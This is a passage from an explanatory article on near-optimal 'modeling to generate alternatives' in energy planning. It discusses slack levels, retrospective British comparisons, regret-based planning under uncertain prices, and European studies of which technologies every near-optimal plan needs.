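| 3.5% | 5% | 16% | 13–23% |
| 8% | 5% | 12% | 9–17% |

Over the full period, the real system cost 9–23% more than the optimum, and the gap remained in every run. Input errors could therefore explain the gap only if they were larger than the ranges Trutnevyte tried. In a few runs, the real system was as cheap as the optimum or cheaper up to 2004. This can happen because the optimum minimizes total cost over all 25 years, so it may cost more in the first 15.

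The real system also differed from the optimum in its mix of plants and its total capacity. In the 1990s British companies rushed to build gas-fired power stations, while the optimum had more new coal and nuclear plants. From about 2005 the country built more and more renewables, which the optimum did not include because the model left out climate policy. When demand fell after the 2008 economic crisis, capacity shrank in the optimum but kept growing in reality.

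Trutnevyte next generated 500 near-optimal plans for each set of inputs, with a slack of 23% at the lower discount rate and 17% at the higher one. With the original inputs, the capacities of coal, gas, oil, nuclear and imports each varied by 10 to 40 GW across these plans. The range of costs included the real system's cost, but this was a weak test, because Trutnevyte had set the slack to the largest excess in the Monte Carlo runs. The range of greenhouse gas emissions also included the real figure. Trutnevyte had not chosen the slack to ensure this, but the range was so wide that this was also a weak test.

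### Does past overspending show willingness to pay?

Lombardi and colleagues say the British result gives narrow support to the usual range of slack. The inference is that people are willing to pay about 9–23% extra for things outside the model because Britain spent that much more than it had to, but a country can also overspend by mistake.

Some of the extra spending was deliberate and served objectives that a least-cost model omits, such as competition and lower emissions. Trutnevyte cites Peter Pearson and Jim Watson, historians of British energy policy, who trace the rush for gas mainly to a policy of bringing new companies into a market dominated by coal. The regulator let regional electricity companies pass the cost of the new gas plants on to customers, despite evidence that the plants might cost more than those they replaced. Later, climate policy favored renewables that were more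 expensive than other power stations.

Hindsight explains another part of the gap. D-EXPANSE used the whole history of prices and demand from the start, so its plan for the 1990s already allowed for the rise in gas prices after 2000 and the drop in demand after 2008. Planners in 1992 could not have known about either, so even a country that always built whatever looked cheapest at the time would have spent more than this optimum.

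The timing of the overspending does not settle the matter, because Britain turned to renewables in the same decade that demand unexpectedly fell. A rough calculation puts most of the overspending in that decade. If the optimum's annual cost were constant, about 70% of its discounted cost would fall in the first 15 years at the 3.5% rate. An excess of 5% in those years and 16% overall would then imply an excess of about 42% in the remaining ten.

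The model's omissions may also have added to the gap. D-EXPANSE left out the costs of air pollution and nuclear waste storage, which would have made the optimum's coal and nuclear plants more expensive. Karkossa (2026), in *Can Optimal Dispatch Models Recreate Reality?*, found a similar problem in a model of how Europe ran its power stations during the 2022 energy crisis, where some of the differences from reality came from policies, operating constraints and outages that the model left out. Including the grid in D-EXPANSE could also have changed the percentage. If the grid added half the optimum's cost to each system, an excess of 16% would fall to about 11%.

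Trutnevyte suggests repeating the exercise with the costs that people expected at the time. That would remove much of the hindsight, so the remaining gap would be closer to the extra amount people knowingly paid. The gap would still include the cost of bad management, and cases in which one group made the choice and another paid for it.

Studies of other countries have not produced a standard figure either. In *Accuracy indicators for evaluating retrospective performance of energy system models*, Wen, Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte (2022) ran D-EXPANSE for 31 European countries from 1990 to 2019 to compare 24 ways of scoring a model against history. Schricker and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fossas-Tenas, Wen and Trutnevyte in which European electricity systems deviated from the optimum by more than 40% over 30 years. In *30.000 ways to reach 55% decarbonization of the European electricity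 sector*, by contrast, Pedersen, Andersen and colleagues (2021) expect the future system to cost about 5% more than the theoretical optimum.

The 40% figure makes it even harder to treat past deviations as willingness to pay, because it seems unlikely that Europeans are happy to pay 40% extra for their electricity. The historical studies give a good reason to look beyond a 2% slack, since real systems often end up well outside it, but they don't show how much more a new plan should be allowed to cost.

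### What people say they would pay

Analysts can also ask stakeholders how much extra cost they would accept. Trutnevyte reports that various stakeholders interviewed in Switzerland said they would accept 30% higher total costs if the energy system met other goals, such as protecting the environment or making the country less dependent on imported energy. Lombardi and colleagues write that recent pilot studies with stakeholders support the usual range of 2% to 20%.

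As Trutnevyte points out, people in an interview do not have to pay, so their answers may be too high. The Swiss answers also depended on what the extra money would buy. Someone who would pay 30% more for energy independence has not agreed to pay 30% more for just any alternative plan. An analyst can use the figure to decide how far to search, but each plan near that limit still needs a benefit that justifies its extra cost.

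### Plans beyond the ceiling

Suppose the river authority's plan P, which costs $100 million, would drain a wetland. Plan R spares the wetland and costs $112 million. If residents value the wetland at $20 million and the plans are otherwise the same to them, R is $8 million better than P. But a slack of 10% limits the cost to $110 million, so no MGA method can produce R.

In general, the analyst loses a better plan whenever

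value of what the model omits > extra cost > slack × lowest cost

This is a serious problem for MGA. If residents know they want to save the wetland, the authority can add that objective to the model. If nobody has thought of the wetland, seeing R would have brought it to their attention, but R is not among the plans they see.

Lombardi and colleagues advise analysts to state how much extra cost they allow and to try both smaller and larger amounts. Neumann and Brown (2021) used five levels between 1% and 8% in *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems*. Repeating the search at several levels shows which kinds of plan appear only when more extra cost is allowed, but not what would appear above the highest level tested.

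A very wide slack has drawbacks too, because a fixed number of plans covers the larger region less well. Many methods also push plans to the cost limit. Trutnevyte found that a large share of the near-optimal British plans cost the maximum allowed, because most of the corners that the random search returned lay on that limit. With 20% slack, people might see a set of plans that nearly all cost 20% more than the optimum, even if similar ones were available for less. An analyst can reduce this problem by fixing the main features of a plan that interests people and then minimizing its cost.

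### Combining alternatives with uncertain prices

A slack of 2% is much smaller than the uncertainty in most long-term prices. Neumann and Brown used forecasts in which a kilowatt of solar capacity costs between €36 and €53 a year, and a kilowatt of battery capacity between €30 and €125. A plan that appears to cost 2% more than the model's optimum could easily turn out to be cheaper, or far more expensive.

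Suppose the town with three sewage sites faces two possible futures. In the first, treatment costs the same as before. In the second, treating a unit costs 11 at A, 10.2 at B and 10 at C.

| Plan | Cost in future 1 | Cost in future 2 | Above the cheapest plan in each future |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 at A | 100 | 110 | 0% and 10% |
| 10 at B | 102 | 102 | 2% and 2% |
| 10 at C | 104 | 100 | 4% and 0% |

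Treating everything at B is the only one of these plans that stays within 2.5% of the lowest cost in both futures. A planner who works out only the optimum for each future will miss it, because B is never the cheapest site.

The most direct way to include uncertain prices is to combine Monte Carlo analysis with MGA. For each random set of inputs, the analyst generates alternatives around the cheapest plan. Trutnevyte's British study did this 500 times for each discount rate, producing 250,500 plans per rate. Li and Trutnevyte (2017), in *Investment appraisal of cost-optimal and near-optimal pathways for the UK electricity sector*, generated 800 pathways to 2050. The UK needed 60–75 GW of generating capacity in 2050 without climate policy, and 100–130 GW if it cut greenhouse gas emissions by 80%.

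Results like these show how much plans can vary when both the prices and the choices change. Their main limitation, as Schricker and colleagues point out, is that each plan is near-optimal only for the inputs that produced it. In the town, the plan to treat everything at A would enter the collection from future 1, and nothing in the collection would show that it costs 10% too much in future 2.

Checking every plan under every set of costs could take a very large number of model runs. Neumann and Brown reduced the work with surrogate models, which are quick formulas that approximate a slow model. They varied the costs of onshore wind, offshore wind, solar, batteries and hydrogen storage in a model of a fully renewable European power system. For each set of costs, they ran 70 searches to find the smallest and largest possible amounts of each of these technologies, of all wind together and of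 transmission lines, at each of the five slack levels.

The full study solved more than 50,000 optimization problems. Some used a coarse model with 37 locations and four-hour time steps, and others used a detailed one with 128 locations and two-hour steps. Neumann and Brown then fitted polynomials to the combined results. One polynomial might predict the smallest possible wind capacity from terms such as the cost of wind, the cost of solar, and the product of the two.

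With such formulas, an analyst can test thousands of new price combinations almost instantly. If 500 GW of solar lies between the smallest and largest amounts possible with 4% slack in 900 of 1,000 combinations, the estimated chance that 500 GW is near-optimal is 90%. This estimate depends on how likely the analyst thinks each price is. It applies to the total amount of solar rather than to a complete plan, because the best wind farms and batteries to pair with that solar may differ between combinations.

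Another approach is to keep only the plans that are near-optimal in every scenario. According to Schricker and colleagues, Grochowicz and others mapped the near-optimal region for each scenario and then found where the regions overlap. They used this method in 2023 to look for European power systems that cope better with variable weather. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (2023), later work by the same group, reports that even a slight increase in cost can make a system more resilient.

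The overlap may be empty. In the town, no plan is within 1% of the lowest cost in both futures, so the analyst would have to accept a larger slack. Finding the overlap also requires computing convex hulls, and studies that use this method have explored at most eight dimensions.

Comparing simple totals is easier but can mislead. Suppose the town must choose one plan before it knows which future will occur. With 2.5% slack, it can leave site B empty in future 1 by treating everything at A, and in future 2 by treating everything at C, so a chart of the sewage sent to B would show zero as acceptable in both futures. But no single plan without B stays within 2.5% in both, because even the best mix of A and C costs about 2.9% more than the minimum.

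### Regret and the German industrial site

Schricker and colleagues avoid this error by searching all scenarios at once, using regret as the measure of cost. If C_s(x) is the cost of plan x in scenario s, and C_s* is the lowest possible cost in that scenario, the plan's regret is

r_s(x) = (C_s(x) − C_s*) ÷ C_s*

For the town, the minimax-regret plan is to treat everything at B, with a largest regret of 2%. The analyst then sets a tolerance r̄ and accepts every plan that satisfies

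C_s(x) ≤ (1 + r̄) C_s* for every scenario s

This works like the ordinary cost ceiling, except that each scenario has its own. If the tolerance is below the minimax regret, no plan meets all the ceilings.

The German site needs electricity, steam, heating and cooling, and the model covers investments there from 2025 to 2045 in five-year steps. Seven scenarios have different prices for electricity, natural gas, hydrogen and carbon dioxide certificates. By 2045, the certificates cost from €74 to €700 a tonne, depending on the scenario.

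Schricker and colleagues first optimized a plan for each scenario as if its prices were certain. Five of the seven plans relied on natural gas and two switched to hydrogen. They then tested each plan in the other scenarios. The plans' largest regrets ranged from 6.1% to 30.9%, and the highest occurred when a plan designed for cheap gas was tested in the scenario where certificates reach €700. Regret averaged 3.2% in scenarios that favored the same fuel as the plan and 10.4% in the others.

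The minimax-regret plan, whose worst-case regret is 2.2%, keeps the gas connection, adds a hydrogen connection in 2040, and installs boilers that can burn either fuel, so the site can use whichever is cheaper. None of the single-scenario plans ended with both connections. Their worst-case regret was as high as 30.9%, and even the best of them had nearly three times the worst-case regret of the minimax plan.

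The team then explored 58 variables, the capacities of different kinds of equipment in different years. With a tolerance of 2.5%, the ranges of possible capacities were on average about 30% as wide as with a tolerance of 10%. At 3.5%, they were about 60% as wide. If the widths had grown linearly from zero at 2.2%, these figures would have been 4% and 17%. Most of the width available at 10% therefore required little more than one percentage point of regret beyond 2.2%.

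Much of that choice is less useful than it seems, because many of the higher capacities are surplus, meaning equipment that a plan adds without replacing anything else. The model hardly runs most of this equipment. Almost all the on-site hydrogen production capacity was surplus. Schricker and colleagues kept surplus capacity in their results because it might be a valuable reserve during outages, which the model doesn't represent.

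The decisions also restrict one another. At 2.5%, fixing one capacity typically left the others with 73% of their ranges, and at 10% it left them with 96%. The tolerance affects which investments look unavoidable. At 2.5%, every plan had renewables on the site and electric heating and cooling by 2030, but at 10% neither was necessary by that date.

All these percentages depend on the seven scenarios. Adding another can only remove plans from the acceptable region, and a price outside the range they cover could raise the minimax plan's cost to much more than 2.2% above the optimum. The method is probably too cautious in one respect, because it fixes all investments up to 2045 in advance, while the owners of a real site could see how prices develop before deciding what to build in 2035 or 2040.

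## What near-optimal energy plans share and where they differ

MGA reached energy modeling in 2011, about 30 years after the sewer and land-use trials, when DeCarolis borrowed it from operations research and applied it to a simple, conceptual model of the American power sector. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (Neumann and Brown, 2019) lists that model as having a single region and a single time step, so it could not show the effects of changes in wind over time. DeCarolis generated nine alternatives, with slack of up to 25%, mainly to show energy modelers that the technique could challenge their preconceptions.

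### The first studies with full energy models

DeCarolis and colleagues followed in 2016 with what they call the first published use of MGA on an energy system optimization model. They used a version of their open-source model, Temoa, that covers American power plants and smaller passenger vehicles from 2015 to 2050 in five-year steps. Compared with a plan that had no climate policy, cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 40% by 2050 raised the total cost by 0.4%, and cutting them by 80% raised it by 1.9%. The team used HSJ to generate four alternatives that met the 40% target under each of four cost ceilings, set at 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% above the cost of the no-policy plan.

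The team tried two ways of penalizing a technology. The first added 1 to the technology's weight each time a plan used it. The second added the technology's share of its sector's output, so if coal supplied 42% of electricity in the first plan and 10% in the second, its weight rose to 0.42 and then to 0.52. The first rule brought in more technologies, but emissions in 2050 always stayed at the maximum allowed. The second rule produced some plans with much lower emissions, so the team chose it.

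With cost ceilings of 1% or 2%, the alternatives cut emissions by between 40% and 75%. One cut them by 63%, mostly with wind, nuclear power and coal plants that capture their carbon, and cost only 0.6% more than the original plan for a 40% cut. Under the 10% ceiling, another plan got nearly 60% of its electricity from natural gas and still met the 40% target. Raising the discount rate from 5% to 10% hardly changed the cheapest plans, but it affected the alternatives about as much as raising the ceiling from 2% to 5%, because expensive equipment built near 2050 then added less to the total cost.

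HSJ missed some near-optimal plans that used more solar power. Solar panels appeared in only two of the 16 alternatives, both under the 10% ceiling, and supplied at most 9% of the electricity. When DeCarolis and colleagues removed the penalty on solar panels and plug-in vehicles but kept it on everything else, solar reached 18% with a ceiling of 2%. Only the model's limit on how fast solar could grow stopped it from going higher. Someone who saw only the first results might have wrongly concluded that solar had no place in an affordable system.

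Price and Keppo applied MGA to the global energy system in *Modelling to generate alternatives* (2017). Their model, TIAM-UCL, divides the world into 16 regions. They looked for plans that differed as much as possible in their total use of ten energy sources, such as coal, gas and wind, between 2010 and 2050. They generated five alternatives at each of three slack levels, first without a climate policy and then with a requirement to halve carbon dioxide emissions by 2050.

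Without a climate policy, a slack of 1% let coal use vary by about 50% in either direction, gas use by about 30%, and oil use by only about 10%. At 10% slack, emissions in 2050 could be almost double those of the cheapest plan. The climate target narrowed most of these ranges. In every plan that met the target, the power sector cut its emissions by 79–93% from 2005 to 2050, while transport still relied heavily on oil.

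Price and Keppo warn that oil's steady share doesn't prove transport needs it. Their search used the slack in the budget wherever it would make the plans differ most. The steady share suggests that replacing oil costs more than making the same amount of difference elsewhere, but spending 10% more might still be enough to transform transport. Some of the difference was also of doubtful value, because the model could make a plan look different by choosing less efficient technologies and burning more fuel.

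### Must-haves, must-avoids and real choices

Neumann and Brown tested more directly whether Europe can do without a technology by minimizing that technology within the slack. If the minimum is above zero, the technology is a must-have and appears in every near-optimal plan. They also maximized it. If the maximum is zero, the technology is a must-avoid and appears in none of them. Bergup and colleagues call anything that appears in some plans but not others a real choice. Technologies that can replace one another are often real choices.

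Both runs add up the technology's capacity over all locations. In a linear model, some near-optimal plan exists for every total between the two results, but not every way of reaching that total is necessarily possible. A must-have technology also doesn't imply a must-have location, because every plan might need wind turbines somewhere without needing them in any particular region.

What near-optimal plans share depends on the slack. In the town with three sewage sites, a slack of 1% lets the town move at most five of the ten units away from site A, so site A is a must-have with a minimum of five units. At 2%, all ten units can go to site B, and site A becomes a real choice. More slack only adds plans, so a minimum can fall and a maximum can rise, but never the reverse. Calling something a must-have therefore means little unless the analyst also gives the slack.

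Antoine Dubois and Damien Ernst extend this to any group of investments in *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems*. A necessary condition is a statement that holds for every near-optimal plan, such as "Europe builds at least 500 GW of wind". If that is true, then "at least 499 GW" is also true but tells planners nothing new, so Dubois and Ernst keep only the strongest version. They represent the group by a list d, with a 1 for each variable in it and a 0 for every other variable. The strongest condition is

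d·x ≥ c*, where c* is the minimum of d·x over the near-optimal region

No near-optimal plan falls below c*, so the condition always holds. Any higher threshold would fail, because at least one near-optimal plan reaches c* exactly. A single run therefore gives a guarantee about plans that nobody has calculated, but the guarantee covers only the group the analyst chose and holds only under the model's assumptions.

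### Results for Europe and Italy

Neumann and Brown modeled a European power system with 100 regions and two-hour time steps over a year. The cheapest fully renewable system costs €246 billion a year. It gets 55% of its electricity from offshore wind, 24% from onshore wind and 16% from solar. They minimized and maximized eight groups of investments at eight levels of slack, for three emissions targets. For the fully renewable system, the minimums were as follows:

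| Investment | Lowest tested slack at which Europe can do without it |
|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 4% |
| Offshore wind | 7.5% |
| Solar | 10% |
| All wind, onshore and offshore | None up to 10%; at least 500 GW remains |
| Hydrogen storage | None up to 10% |
| New transmission capacity | None up to 10% |

The thresholds may be a little lower, because the team tested only eight levels. Batteries were not essential either. Even a slack of 0.5%, about €1.2 billion a year, allowed onshore wind to change by around 200 GW in either direction and offshore wind by around 150 GW. Total wind capacity could change by only about 100 GW, which suggests that much of the flexibility came from replacing one kind of wind with the other.

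At 10% slack, the options ranged from nearly doubling today's transmission network to reinforcing it marginally. A connection between northern and southern Germany was one of the few links that remained when the model built as little transmission as possible. If emissions were cut by 80% instead of 100%, Europe could avoid new transmission by spending 2% more.

Stricter targets thus created more must-haves, but they also widened the ranges for many technologies, because the whole system was larger. Price and Keppo found less variety under a climate target, which seems to contradict this, but they reported variation as a share of what the cheapest plan used, while Neumann and Brown reported it in gigawatts.

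Dubois and Ernst also studied Europe, with one region per country and a 99% cut in emissions. Their cheapest plan has a combined 862 GW of onshore wind, offshore wind and large solar farms. That total never fell below 600 GW, even at 20% slack, although onshore wind and solar could each fall to zero. Battery capacity could fall from 249 GW to zero at 5% slack.

*Multi-objective near-optimal necessary conditions for multi-sectoral planning* differs from Neumann and Brown's study in finding offshore wind essential, with at least 200 GW needed at 10% slack. This is probably because the two models make different amounts of land available. Dubois and Ernst allowed at most 447 GW of onshore wind in the whole of Europe. In Neumann and Brown's system, any plan without offshore wind needs more than 500 GW onshore, which Dubois and Ernst's model would rule out. A government that read only one of these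 studies could reach the wrong conclusion about offshore wind, because the need for it depends on how much land people will accept turbines on.

Lombardi, Pickering and colleagues (2020) introduced SPORES in *Policy Decision Support for Renewables Deployment through Spatially Explicit Practically Optimal Alternatives*. They modeled a carbon-free Italian power system for 2050, with 20 regions, to study where to build as well as what to build. The cheapest plan would raise Sardinia's share of the country's wind capacity from 11% to 19.5%, although only 2.7% of Italians live there. It would also add a power line from Sicily's market zone to the mainland that would run at only 26% of capacity on average.

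The team generated 178 alternatives at each of three slacks. The table shows which investments appeared in all of them.

| Investment | 5% slack | 10% slack | 20% slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power lines to other countries | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lines between Italian zones, onshore wind, pumped hydro, bioenergy | Yes | No | No |
| Batteries, offshore wind, making gas from electricity | No | No | No |

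At 10% slack, every plan used at least 15% of Italy's solar potential. Bioenergy could be replaced, but doing so was expensive. Avoiding 4 GW of it took 36–45 GW of additional renewables and about 6 GW of storage, because bioenergy plants can generate power on demand. The study's summary describes both solar and storage as vital, although at least one plan had no batteries. Both can be true if Italy needs some form of storage but not necessarily batteries.

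These results are weaker evidence than a direct minimum, because a technology that appears in 178 plans could still be missing from a plan nobody generated. The reverse can also happen, as it did with Temoa's solar panels. Still, solar appears at every slack level, including 20%, which is good evidence that an Italian plan without it would be expensive.

But whether solar is necessary also depends on the area the model covers. Neumann and Brown found that, with a 95% emissions cut, any one country, including Italy, could give up any one technology while total European costs stayed within 5% of the minimum. Its neighbors would make up the difference. That 5% was about €10 billion a year, which is a lot to spend on one country's preference.

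### Doing without one technology or both

These results can't safely be combined. Europe can do without onshore wind at 4% slack and without offshore wind at 7.5%, but it can't do without both, even at 10%.

Suppose a country needs 100 TWh of electricity a year. It has good sites for 60 TWh of onshore wind at €50 million per TWh, and poorer sites where onshore wind costs €54 million per TWh. Offshore wind costs €52 million per TWh, and solar with enough storage costs €70 million per TWh. The cheapest plan costs €5,080 million, so with a slack of 10%, plans can cost up to €5,588 million.

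| Plan | Onshore wind (TWh) | Offshore wind (TWh) | Solar with storage (TWh) | Cost (€ million) | Above the minimum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheapest | 60 | 40 | 0 | 5,080 | 0% |
| No onshore wind | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5,200 | 2.4% |
| No offshore wind | 100 | 0 | 0 | 5,160 | 1.6% |
| Least wind within the slack | 60 | 11.8 | 28.2 | 5,588 | 10% |
| No wind | 0 | 0 | 100 | 7,000 | 37.8% |

Minimizing either onshore or offshore wind alone brings it to zero, but minimizing their sum leaves about 72 TWh. A near-optimal plan can therefore omit either kind, because the other can replace it cheaply, but it can't omit both. A chart with one bar for each technology would show both bars reaching zero and hide the 72 TWh minimum for wind as a whole.

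In *Near-Optimal Solutions for Unpopular Infrastructure*, Brown (2022) explained the European results to people who work on power grids and warned, "We cannot do all these things at once". In this otherwise careful summary, Brown writes that Europe could avoid grid expansion altogether at 10% slack, but the original study still had a marginal reinforcement.

Likewise, any one European country can reject wind turbines at modest cost, but it doesn't follow that all of them can at once. Dubois and Ernst found that once the slack exceeded 2.5%, no single power line between countries needed expansion, but the network as a whole always did. The cheapest plan tripled the network's initial size, and at 10% slack about half of that expansion was still necessary.

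In another case, Belgium could eliminate or nearly eliminate any one of three main energy imports, but it could not become self-sufficient. *Multi-objective near-optimal necessary conditions* modeled the country's whole energy system for 2035 with two objectives, cost and the energy used to build and run the system. The lowest-cost plan imports 202 TWh a year. When the study minimized imports of renewable methanol, gas and electricity one at a time, each fell to zero or nearly zero if both objectives were allowed to be 5% worse. Total imports never fell below 174 TWh a year, even when both could be 50% worse, because Belgium doesn't have enough energy of its own to meet demand within the emissions limit.

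Analysts can avoid the mistake by minimizing groups of technologies as well as single ones. They can't try every group, since ten technologies form 1,023 groups. At the average of 6.5 hours per run that Neumann and Brown reported, doing the runs one after another would take about nine months. It makes sense to start with groups of technologies that do the same job, such as the two kinds of wind or the different kinds of storage. Once people have made a first choice, the analyst can also add it to the model and recalculate the remaining minimums.

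### Newer studies

In *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways*, Kchaou, Contino and Coppitters (2025) studied how Belgium could import 20 TWh of hydrogen a year from Morocco. Solar panels and wind turbines in Morocco would power electrolyzers, which make hydrogen by splitting water. Ships or pipelines would then carry the hydrogen, or ammonia, methane or methanol made from it. The team mapped the near-optimal region for each option at 10% slack.

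Kchaou and colleagues found that the electrolyzer was the only must-have for hydrogen, ammonia and methane. Solar, wind, batteries and hydrogen storage could each fall to zero. Methanol also needed about 12 GW of solar and 16 GWh of hydrogen storage, because methanol plants have to run continuously. Their conclusion that "no single technology mix is essential" is correct, but every plan needs solar or wind because the modeled system has no grid connection or other source of power. They also caution against "cherry picking" from the ranges.

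About a million plans, grouped and summarized in a decision tree, show how the choices depend on one another. For the three carriers other than hydrogen, the tree splits first on how much wind to build. A lot of wind leads to ammonia or methane, while little wind combined with large batteries and large hydrogen stores leaves only methanol. A planner can follow the tree more easily than a table of separate ranges.

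The 10% slack in this study applies to each option separately. Hydrogen delivered by pipeline costs €91 per MWh, while ammonia delivered by ship costs €180 after conversion back to hydrogen. So an ammonia plan can count as near-optimal and still cost about twice as much as the cheapest way to deliver the hydrogen. Like other linear models, this one leaves out economies of scale.

*Diverse Solutions in Energy System Optimization* (Sinha, 2024) describes alternative routes to net-zero emissions in the United States, drawn from work for the Open Energy Outlook, an energy modeling project. One route cuts emissions from electricity further and relies more on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Another uses more electricity and captures more carbon at power plants and factories. Each route represents a group of similar plans, and Sinha warns that such groups can be biased if the search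 has not explored the near-optimal region thoroughly.

*Diversity of options to eliminate fossil fuels and reach carbon neutrality* (Pickering, Lombardi and Pfenninger, 2022) had already presented 441 designs for Europe's entire energy system within 10% of the lowest cost. Unlike Belgium, Europe as a whole did not need to import energy. The two results are compatible because Belgium could import energy from elsewhere in Europe.

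### Use by governments and grid operators

Hajikazemi and Steinke describe MGA as widely used in energy system studies. Most of the studies discussed here come from universities, and there is little public evidence that governments or grid operators have based official plans on MGA. Some may use it internally without saying so.

The closest official case is probably the U.S. Energy Information Administration's suggestion to use MGA in its new model, but no published plan has yet come from that suggestion. One of the researchers on the Belgian study worked in the research department of RTE, the French grid operator. *Is an 'optimal' solution desirable in practice?* (Lombardi, 2021) presented SPORES at an exchange on modeling for national energy and climate plans. The slides are hosted by the Energy Community, which brings the European Union together with neighboring countries. Brown mentions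 SEEDS, a European-funded project that aimed to combine near-optimal plans with feedback from stakeholders. These examples show contact between researchers and planners, but not that MGA changed an official decision.

Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) is preparing a plan for where to put power generation, hydrogen production and storage. Regen's *Optimising for fairness* (2026) reported in June that the energy secretary would choose one of six potential pathways that summer, and NESO's *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan (SSEP) FAQs* refer to a separate report on the pathway options. MGA's inventors intended it to give decision-makers several plans to choose from, as the minister would have here. But planners can also produce several pathways by changing the assumptions, so we can't tell from the number of options which method NESO used.

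Researchers name computing time as one of several barriers to wider use. Neumann and Brown's 1,968 runs would have taken about 11 months if run one after another, though they ran many in parallel. Price and Keppo stopped their global model at 2050 instead of 2100 to make the calculations manageable. Lombardi (2022) points out that the number of possible alternatives is practically infinite, and that no realistic amount of computing can reveal all the variety in a detailed model.

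The results are also hard to use. Price and Keppo note that a set of plans is harder to interpret and communicate than a single plan. DeCarolis and colleagues thought that even charts of 16 plans could overwhelm an analyst, so they made a one-page summary instead. Bergup and colleagues found only one clear must-have among their 691 plans for the campus in Bochum, a technology that had no substitute. They concluded that this limited MGA's value for making a decision. They found clearer patterns only after ranking the plans by what stakeholders wanted, which showed that all the preferred plans included certain technologies.

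Governments also have to decide what to build first, but many of the studies above design a system for a single future year. Schricker and colleagues say that MGA has rarely been applied to transition pathways. They note that Price and Keppo's study and the research behind Sinha's American routes did model pathways, but explored only totals over the whole period. A government deciding whether a power line can wait until 2040 would need to know the minimum needed in each decade.

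## Whether different plans differ on the objectives left out

Studies of Europe's power system show that near-optimal plans can differ by hundreds of gigawatts. The people who choose among them care about noise, views, farmland and many other things that the models leave out. MGA depends on the premise that plans with very different decisions will often differ on those things too. Brill, Chang and Hopkins stated this premise cautiously in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, writing that some plans "may be significantly better" than others on unmodeled issues.

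The mathematics gives the premise partial support. Suppose the omitted objective is a weighted sum of the model's variables, h·x, where h lists how much a unit of each variable adds to it. Two plans x and y then differ on it by h·(x − y), and

|h·(x − y)| ≤ h_max × (metropolitan distance between x and y)

where h_max is the largest weight in h, ignoring signs. Plans that are close together therefore can't differ much on such an objective unless one of the weights is very large. But plans that are far apart can still score the same, as when a treatment plant moves to a site with just as many neighbors.

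### Testing MGA with a hidden objective

An analyst can test the premise directly by hiding an objective from the model:

1. Choose an objective that the analyst can measure, and leave it out of the model.
2. Generate alternatives in the usual way.
3. Score the alternatives and the cheapest plan on the hidden objective.
4. Optimize the hidden objective within the same slack, to find the best score that any plan could have achieved.

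In the town with three sewage sites, suppose again that site A can hold only nine units and that the slack is 5%. The cheapest plan puts nine units at A and one at B, and HSJ's only alternative puts all ten at C. Let the hidden objective be the number of homes the smell reaches. Each unit treated at the one quiet site affects one home, and each unit treated at either of the other two affects six.

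| Quiet site | Homes affected by the cheapest plan | By HSJ's alternative | By the best plan within the slack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 55 | 60 | 10 |

If C is the quiet site, HSJ finds the best possible plan. If B is the quiet site, HSJ's alternative is worse than the cheapest plan, although a plan that affects only ten homes was available. The same two plans pass one test and fail the other, so an analyst would need to repeat the test with many hidden objectives.

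The test also needs a control group of the same number of near-optimal plans, chosen without regard to how much they differ from each other. If those plans did just as well on the hidden objective, making the alternatives different would not have helped.

There is little evidence from tests like this. Chang, Brill and Hopkins came close in 1979 with a hypothetical land-use trial, in which HSJ's plans differed on an unmodeled issue. But in a later summary, Chang and colleagues mentioned only "numerous" plans and gave neither the slack nor the size of the gain, so the summary does not show how much better the best plan was.

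*Genetic algorithm approaches for addressing unmodeled objectives in optimization problems* (2000) compared two ways of using genetic algorithms for MGA on problems too complex for the usual solvers. The one with operators designed for MGA produced plans that performed better on the modeled objectives and differed more from one another. It also worked on a realistic air quality problem. These results concern how well the algorithms search. On unmodeled objectives, the abstract states only that different plans "may differ considerably", which is no stronger than what Brill, Chang and Hopkins claimed.

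The Hickory Creek trial included a hidden objective by accident, since its model gave no value to the peak flow downstream.

### Scoring energy plans afterwards

Energy researchers have since done something similar on a larger scale, generating near-optimal plans and scoring them on objectives left out of the model. In *The optimal is not always the best*, De Tomás-Pascual, Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) scored plans for Portugal's energy system on their environmental impacts. Patankar, Sarkela-Basset and colleagues (2022) scored plans on land use in *Land Use Trade-offs in Decarbonization of Electricity Generation in the American West*. The table compares their results with those from Hickory Creek. Hopkins and colleagues set no ceiling there, but all five plans came within 10% of the highest rent.

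| Study | Slack | Alternatives | What the model left out | Range compared with the optimal plan |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Hopkins and colleagues | 10% | 5 | Peak flow downstream | 10% lower to 50% higher |
| De Tomás-Pascual and colleagues | 10% | 260 | Five life-cycle impacts | 50% lower to 350% higher |
| Patankar and colleagues | 10% | 160 | Wind and solar on risky land | 36% lower to 46% higher |

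In all three studies, near-optimal plans differed a lot on the omitted objective. But the worst alternative was further from the optimal plan on that objective than the best one was, so someone who picked a different plan without checking its score could easily have made things worse. None of the studies had a control group, so they do not show whether plans whose decisions differed more also differed more on the omitted objective.

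The Portuguese study used SPORES to design carbon-neutral energy systems for 2050. Of the 260 plans, 180 came from batches that each minimized or maximized one of nine technologies, such as onshore wind or batteries. The researchers then applied life-cycle assessment, which adds up the impacts of equipment, starting with mining and manufacture. They scored the plans on climate change, land use, water use, materials and ecotoxicity, and measured ecotoxicity by nutrient pollution of fresh water.

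The cheapest plan compared better with the alternatives on some impacts than on others. More than three-quarters of the alternatives used less land, about half did less harm to the climate, and fewer than a quarter did better on materials. If a planner drew four of the 260 plans at random, the chance that at least one used less land than the cheapest plan would be over 99%, but the chance that at least one did better on materials would be no more than 68%. The number of alternatives a planner needs could therefore depend on which objective the model omits.

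Much of the variation came from whether plans relied on wind or on solar with batteries. Plans with more battery output scored worse on materials, with a rank correlation of 0.9 (1 would mean that both measures ranked the plans identically). Open-field solar was almost as strongly linked to water use, because making silicon for the panels takes a lot of water. Plans with more onshore wind tended to have less battery output and open-field solar, so their overall impacts were lower.

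De Tomás-Pascual and colleagues also measured how varied the electricity supply was within each plan, using the Gini-Simpson index:

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + ...)

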